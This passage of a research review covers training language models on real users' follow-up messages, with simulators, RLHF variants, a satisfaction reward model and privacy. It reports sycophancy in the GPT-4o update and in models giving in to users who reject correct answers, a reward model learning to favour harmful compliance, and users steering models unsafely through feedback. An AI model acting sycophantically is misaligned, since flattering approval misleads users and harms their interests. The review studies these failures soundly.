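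Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-played users being too predictable. Given the same history and reply, a role-playing model tends to produce much the same next message, so training covers only a narrow set of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience, which leads to conversation histories the assistant has never seen in training. This is another form of covariate shift, caused by the user's messages instead of the model's. Consistent with this, an assistant trained with role-played users fell further behind in later rounds when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but not when tested with a role-playing one.

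The experiments didn't vary predictability on its own, though. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages raised the win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%, about a third of the way to the fine-tuned simulator's 68.4%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on more realistic requests, regardless of how users react later.

Fine-tuning on chat logs also doesn't make a simulator realistic in every setting. UserLM-8B, an earlier model whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and it included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did. Customer-service tasks require the simulator to keep to an assigned role and set of facts, which it doesn't learn to do from ordinary chat logs. Even in ordinary chat, a simulator may become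 less realistic as the assistant improves, because the simulator was trained on people's responses to older models.

### The next message as feedback

In conversation analysis, each turn shows how the speaker understood the previous one. A user's next message can therefore serve as feedback on the model's reply from the person who made the request, who may already have tried to use the answer. This feedback reflects one more turn of the conversation than a single-turn label does, but it still doesn't show how the conversation ended.

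Most follow-up messages express no clear opinion of the reply. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample checked by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the reply.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found much more feedback in the same collection. In about 36% of messages after the first in a conversation, users tried their request again with some feedback, and in another 7% they repeated it without any. The paper's definition of feedback is broader because it includes messages that refine a request, such as "Could you provide more details?" A user can write that after a good reply, so the measured amount of negative feedback in a log depends partly on whether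 the classifier counts refinements as complaints.

### Rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues turn such messages into preference pairs. Their method, RLHI, works as follows:

1. Find a message in which the user gives feedback on a reply.
2. Have the model rewrite the reply using that feedback.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, or if it fails other quality checks.
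4. Train with DPO, using the history from before the feedback, with the rewrite preferred and the original rejected.

The model thus learns to give immediately what the user had to ask for. It also receives a short profile of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. In a second version of RLHI, a reward model uses this profile to pick the best and worst of 64 candidate replies, so the method doesn't need feedback on the reply.

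Jin and colleagues had an AI judge compare Llama 3.1 8B's replies, before and after training, with ChatGPT's original ones in users' held-out conversations. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and to 51.3% with the second version. Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama and preferred the trained models' replies 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

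Much of this gain doesn't depend on what users wrote. When the model rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback, training still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the feedback added about 6 of the nearly 20 points. On AlpacaEval, the two kinds of rewrite gave almost the same result, 35.2% and 34.7%, up from 20.9%. Removing the quality filters cut the gain on users' conversations to 2.5 points. The training data also kept users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so users were often complaining about a different reply from the one in the training pair.

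### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's message without writing a new reply. Their method, a form of self-distillation, computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the old reply twice. The first time, the model sees only the history h. The second time, it also sees the user's next message x. The training signal for token yᵢ is the log-ratio

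log P(yᵢ | h, x, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | h, earlier tokens)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that adding the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.8 to 0.1. The signals are then

"YES": log(0.75/0.6) = 0.22

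comma: log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08

Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model learns to stop after the answer. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have counted against "YES" as well. When the next message is unrelated, the two probabilities are usually similar, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen because it contains feedback. Qwen3 8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Qwen3 4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3 8B improved about half as much on AlpacaEval and IFEval and became slightly worse at the hard prompts.

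The method relies on the model answering better once it has read the user's next message. This works for a complaint about format, but a user may also insist that a correct answer is wrong. If the model gives in, as many do in tests of multi-turn sycophancy, the second calculation will favour the wrong answer and training will move the first answer towards it. Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose slightly after training on WildFeedback. There is therefore no sign of widespread damage, but MMLU-Pro doesn't include users who push back.

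### A reward model for satisfaction

Peng and colleagues' WildReward learns to predict how satisfied the user will be. They labelled 186,000 replies from 1 to 4 according to the user's reaction: explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. They left out the neutral cases that remained after a search for implicit approval. The model estimates the chance that the label is above each level, and the reward for a reply is

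R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Unlike preference pairs, these labels put replies from different conversations on one scale. WildReward was better than reward models fitted to preference pairs at predicting whether users in held-out conversations had reacted well or badly.

When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to choose DPO pairs from the current model's replies, Llama 3.1 8B's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, it rose to 60.4. When they instead used WildReward to rank replies collected before training, the average reached only 58.6, perhaps because the stored replies no longer matched what the model was writing.

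### Complaints about good replies

Users can be displeased with a reply that was right. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous will often complain when the model refuses, and training on that complaint teaches the model to comply. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. They measured the effect on a smaller version of WildReward.

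| Training data | Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | Prefers an answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model nearly always gave answering the higher score. A policy trained on its scores would probably have become less safe, even though only a tiny share of the labels were wrong.

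Other feedback is reasonable but reflects a personal preference. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to judge whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that 47.9% of the complaints should.

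Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining feedback is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on it improved scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark. Having a strong model use the feedback to revise a reply was not necessarily better than having it answer from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such weak results to the AI judges used in these tests. In their experiments on real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's problem from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

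AI judges may well overlook useful corrections, but these figures rely on another AI judge's labels of what counts as fixed. On real conversations, those labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (κ = 0.24). The judge also checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours a model that was shown the request. The results are better evidence that models can act on feedback than that the feedback was warranted.

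### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory, which OpenAI found made sycophancy worse in some cases.

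OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. If people liked being agreed with, their ratings would have encouraged agreement in training and then made the trial look successful.

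In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This fits the argument that feedback on single replies misses later harm, but the update combined several changes, and neither statement reports a test of the ratings alone.

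### Sorting feedback before learning from it

Some newer methods try to decide what a piece of feedback is useful for before training on it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, which splits each message into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. The last column gives each category's share of real users' feedback, as sorted by Qwen3 8B.

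| Kind of point | Example | How the model learns from it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix: any valid answer must satisfy it | Correcting a fact | It changes its default answers | 19.4% |
| Spec: one acceptable refinement among others | Asking for a kitchen analogy | It learns when such a refinement would help | 42.9% |
| Null: no reliable guidance | Asking for an unrelated poem | It doesn't learn from it | 37.7% |

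For fixes, SLIFT uses self-distillation, but the model sees only the selected points instead of the whole message. For refinements, a second component reads the request and the model's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Without the examples that taught this component to leave drafts alone, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score on IFEval fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, apparently because of unnecessary changes.

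With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3 8B's average on MemoryBench, a test of learning from past conversations, from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary self-distillation reached 49.6. With real feedback, the Ministral model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate over the logged replies on held-out requests from real users rose by only 1.1 points. These tests measure different things, but feedback quality probably also affected the gains. Li and colleagues found that feedback was relevant, specific and actionable enough to use fully in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones.

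SLIFT uses the model being trained to do the sorting, so it can only be as reliable as that model's judgement. A complaint about a correct refusal should count as Null, but a model that wrongly accepts the complaint could treat it as a Fix. The benchmarks above don't test for this error. Peng and colleagues' corrections similarly depend on a language model correctly identifying which refusals were justified.

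### Privacy

Logged feedback is often personal because people use chat models for personal things. Suh and colleagues restricted their user study to predefined writing tasks partly because open-ended requests, such as rewriting a private email, could identify participants. Peng and colleagues believe WildChat's anonymisation is adequate. RLHI raises a further privacy concern because it builds a profile of each user from their past conversations. Jin and colleagues leave privacy protections to future work. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance when developers train on users' conversations, and warn that some users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Simulators don't remove the need for consent, since the best one in Suh and colleagues' study had learned from real users' messages.
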